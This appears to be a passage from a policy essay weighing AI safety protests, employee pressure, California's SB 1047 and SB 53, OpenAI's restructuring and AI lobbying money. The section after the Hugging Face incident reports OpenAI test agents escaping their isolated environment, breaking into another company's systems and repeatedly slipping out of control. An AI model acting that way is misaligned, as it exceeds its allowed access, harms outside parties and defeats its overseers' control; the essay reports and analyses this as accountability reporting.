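Guido Reichstadter, a StopAI co-founder, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025. He wanted the company to stop developing dangerous AI and use its resources to seek an international halt, and wanted Amodei to justify risking other people's lives. Two weeks later Anthropic had not publicly responded, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi fainted and stopped on doctors' advice.

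Trazzi's demand was easier for a lab in a race to accept because he asked Google DeepMind to halt only if other companies did too. PauseAI (2026) says Hassabis has since expressed support for a pause. Even if the hunger strike influenced him, expressing support does not commit Google DeepMind to halting.

Protests can also damage the cause. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a StopAI co-founder was threatening to kill people at the company's offices. Five months later a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted in PauseAI's online forum, but both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Goldman also quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, who thinks that talk of imminent extinction radicalises anxious young people even when it doesn't call for violence. Mauro Lubrano,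 who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against treating people who want regulation or a pause as if they were violent extremists. Threats of violence also give labs an excuse to keep all protesters at a distance, including those with modest demands.

Crowds have grown since 2025. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated that a march past several companies' London offices in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. The marchers' worries ranged from extinction to artists' livelihoods and data centres' water use. A coalition this broad can draw a crowd more easily than it can agree on a single, checkable demand of the kind that made cage-free campaigns work.

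Much of the protest at AI labs' offices is now aimed at governments. Students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington building for two hours on 10 August 2026 carried signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, describes the action as part of a campaign in more than 20 states aimed at politicians. In October, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office and protesters in 50 cities and campuses called for a freeze on AI development and for Congress to regulate AI.

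On 14 November Trazzi, who now leads a group called Stop the AI Race, brought about 150 people to OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty between the United States and China. One of them, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis, said the argument against slowing down alone applies to countries as well as labs (Skai.gr, *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI could not have signed such a treaty, so its failure to respond is weak evidence about whether this kind of protest works.

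### Employees

Employees have forced a lab to change course faster than any outside campaign, though in the clearest example they were not asking for more caution. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had not cited a dispute over safety, but they had a legal duty to the company's charitable mission. The staff revolt showed that they could not enforce that mission against the chief executive. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, which Altman's removal had put in doubt.

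In May 2024 former OpenAI employees won a change that made it easier for them to criticize the company. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he expected to forfeit about $1.7 million. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Within a week OpenAI had promised not to take shares anyone had earned and had released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

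The former employees and Vox clearly deserve the credit, because OpenAI reversed itself so soon after the story came out. The demand was also ideal for a pressure campaign, because OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping the threat and did not have to slow its research. Anyone who had signed could check whether the company kept its word, and potential recruits had an obvious reason to care.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked for more in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also wanted protection for people who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed.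 OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. No lab publicly agreed to all four demands. Protecting such disclosures would have been a much bigger concession than the one on shares, because labs would have lost control over what the public learned.

The dispute over who may disclose what to outsiders resumed in 2026. On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Later that month OpenAI's president signed an accord with the White House in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Within days of the signing, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became public in October.

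OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Associated Press quoted the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other supporters of whistleblowers, presents their side at length. Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an error by OpenAI's IT department, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

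Koch and his co-authors are advocates, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more confidential information. But it had published none when they wrote, so outsiders could not tell whether it had punished a leak or discouraged legitimate contact with evaluators. In either case, the dismissals give remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators, which weakens the outside checks that OpenAI had just promised to accept. OpenAI could easily replace the three people it dismissed, but employees have the most power when a lab could not survive their departure, as with the 700 who might have left OpenAI in 2023.

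## What lobbying and legal action have achieved

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Lab employees have also lobbied for laws their employers opposed. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of the leading labs urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill on AI safety and liability that the state legislature had just passed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its sponsors included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

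SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as an attack that caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down completely.

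OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive companies out of the state. Anthropic objected to an early version, won amendments that limited the state's power to punish a lab before any harm occurred, and then told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported the bill. Most of these labs fought the bill even though it would have covered their rivals too, which suggests that labs don't resist safety measures mainly because they fear slowing down while their rivals don't. They may have feared lawsuits more than delay.

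Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, regardless of their use, when smaller and more specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that this might give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener drew on their report for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

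| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Required, but each lab chooses what it promises |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
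| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. A lab that breaks its own framework can now be fined.

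SB 53's fines are small, though. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat. Three violations of SB 53 would cost at most $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company its main duties cover. A lab that obeys SB 53 probably does so more to protect its reputation or avoid a long investigation than to avoid the fine.

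### Complaints under SB 53

When the law was about a month old, The Midas Project, the watchdog that began by campaigning against Cognition, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the release.

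OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, also reported that OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The dispute shows a weakness in letting labs write their own rules, because a vague rule is harder to break and the lab can explain afterwards what it meant.

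The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to rate every new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to the tests it had published under its older Preparedness Framework. But as The Midas Project noted, that framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI may have rated the models privately, or may read its promise differently, but its general denial did not explain the missing ratings.

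OpenAI has two safety frameworks, one voluntary and one written to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's duties as a charity, calls the legal version "watered-down". The voluntary Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches a critical level of danger and to work with outside testers. The legal one omits the commitment to stop and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. It also applies mostly to models that customers use, whereas the voluntary one covers models that OpenAI uses internally.

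OpenAI says that the voluntary framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the legal one explains how its practices meet regulators' requirements. The legal framework also covers loss of control, which the voluntary one does not. Still, a company that may choose its own legal duties has a reason to choose few, so SB 53 creates the same incentive to promise less that Johnston saw in pressure campaigns.

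California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces SB 53. In February his office declined to say whether it was investigating the first complaint, and no fine under the law is on record. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but he relied mainly on much older laws.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta already had power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. State attorneys general supervise charitable assets, so OpenAI answered to the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Under the plan, its nonprofit parent would no longer control the business.

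Not For Private Gain formed to oppose the plan. In an open letter in April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and Nobel laureates asked the two attorneys general to stop it. The next month OpenAI said that it had decided, after talks with both attorneys general, to keep the nonprofit in control. The coalition deserves some credit for making the legal case in public, but the officials had the power to block the deal, and Musk was also suing to prevent it.

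In June, The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, a collection of documents and former insiders' statements about OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety culture. The collection came too late to have caused OpenAI's retreat in May, but it gave critics and officials a single record to use before the final terms were settled.

OpenAI also put pressure on its critics. In the second half of 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode and The Midas Project, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, which made some questions reasonable, but OpenAI also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53. The Midas Project had taken no part in the case and said it had never received money from Musk. Johnston said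 insurers then refused to cover the group. A large lab can afford such a dispute far more easily than a watchdog with a handful of staff.

The attorneys general allowed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, the most important was that directors deciding on safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions and halt the release of a model. The nonprofit also appoints the company's directors, and its stake in the business is now worth almost $200 billion.

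The coalition nevertheless called the outcome "a major loss for the public". OpenAI had removed its cap on investors' profits, and the nonprofit kept full control only over safety and security. Almost the same people sit on both boards, so directors who are supposed to ignore profit in one meeting have a duty to pursue it in another. The safety committee's members are all part-time, and the coalition found no evidence that the committee had its own staff.

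The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company had not resisted. No protest outside a lab is known to have delayed a model. But Kolter did not give the dates or reasons, and the committee existed before the agreements, so it might have obtained both delays without them.

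The agreements also required OpenAI to appoint a second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. It chose Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card* complains that this was the bare minimum and that OpenAI "just barely" met the deadline, although it had about six weeks to spare. The report's objection to the board's make-up is stronger, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

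### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident changed OpenAI's position on regulation more than two years of lobbying had.

On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman and told the company to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked it to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that the testing was safe. They warned that OpenAI might have broken existing consumer protection and data privacy laws, so they did not need a special AI law to act.

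On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its model training and would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. It had paused some work on Astra, a new model that it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A longer halt to training and evaluation of its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

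No court or regulator had ordered either pause. The first was also consistent with OpenAI's own framework, so the attorneys general don't deserve all the credit. But possible lawsuits from fifteen states gave OpenAI more reason than usual to follow its own policy, and the pauses burdened the company far more than any concession outside campaigners had won. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

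Three days after announcing the August pause, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require labs to monitor models during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout. OpenAI also asked Newsom for shutdown controls and independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. SB 1047 would have required both.

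Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them, though he added that they might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom in 2025 that heavy compliance costs hurt young companies most. Its change of mind could be both sincere and self-interested. Lobbyists can use it whatever the motive, because a lab that has asked for audits will find it harder to argue later that they are unworkable.

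OpenAI had asked for a stricter law, but California Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued it under existing laws on 16 November, seeking civil penalties and a court order to make its testing safer. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

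In the state's suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while ignoring its own policies. If a court agrees, labs could face legal penalties for breaking voluntary safety commitments, which would make those commitments more valuable. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

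Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. Unlike Bonta, they want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge would probably find it much easier to order one company to test its models more safely than to stop most of an industry.

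### Money against regulation

AI companies and their investors can also outspend most of the people lobbying for safety. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in 2025, campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules for AI. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who together with his wife, Anna, promised $50 million.

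The best-known target of the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, $21.3 million of it for or against Bores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost in June. Other factors may have decided the race, but legislators considering similar bills will have noticed how much opponents were prepared to spend.

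OpenAI insisted that Brockman was funding the super PAC privately. But Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the company, quotes a Washington policy strategist who says congressional offices treated the group's wishes as OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff were also unhappy, and several together gave more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC. In June Brockman told colleagues that he felt terrible about the distraction. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that he had given $25 million and had no plans to give more.

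The backlash therefore kept up to $25 million out of the campaign against regulation. This helped safety lobbyists, though it came largely from pressure on a company and its president. Leading the Future could still operate, with $34 million in cash in late October.

That money was less effective in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. These figures combine two industries, so they are weak evidence about Leading the Future alone.

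The results are also only weak evidence that voters reward candidates for supporting AI safety laws. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives much of the credit to anger about data centres. But a politician who opposes a data centre because of its electricity use may have no view on how labs should test their models. Still, the defeats weaken the threat that an AI super PAC can end the career of anyone who regulates the industry.

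### State laws and Congress

Congress could undo much of what lobbyists have won in California by overriding state AI laws, a step known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, a tactic the federal government has also used against state egg laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more AI laws.

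Members of Congress have since sought a compromise in which federal rules would replace state ones. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

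The Senate's terms could be a good trade for safety advocates. A duty of care resembles the central requirement of SB 1047, and a power to block models goes further than anything in SB 53. A weak federal law that overrode SB 53 would leave advocates worse off than no federal law. They would also need to check whether preemption covered general consumer-protection laws, which attorneys general have so far used more forcefully than SB 53.

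Congress has been slow to act on AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills, including one that included outside audits, had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. A broad AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending in mid-November. State laws remain in force for now, and the most demanding federal proposals are still drafts.

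### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, has kept unusually clear records of its lobbying results. Between late 2024 and May 2025 it briefed more than 70 British lawmakers on the risks from advanced AI. Many had never discussed the subject in detail. ControlAI asked them to sign a public statement saying that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security and that Britain should introduce binding regulation for the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers had signed.

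ControlAI needed few resources to find supporters this way, but some of the lawmakers who agreed to meet were probably sympathetic already, and it had no comparison group. Its request was also modest, since the governing Labour Party had promised such regulation in its 2024 manifesto. ControlAI was in effect pressing the government to keep a pledge, as animal campaigners do with food companies. Signing is easy for a lawmaker, but a bill needs ministers' support and time in Parliament, and Britain had still not passed one by December 2026.
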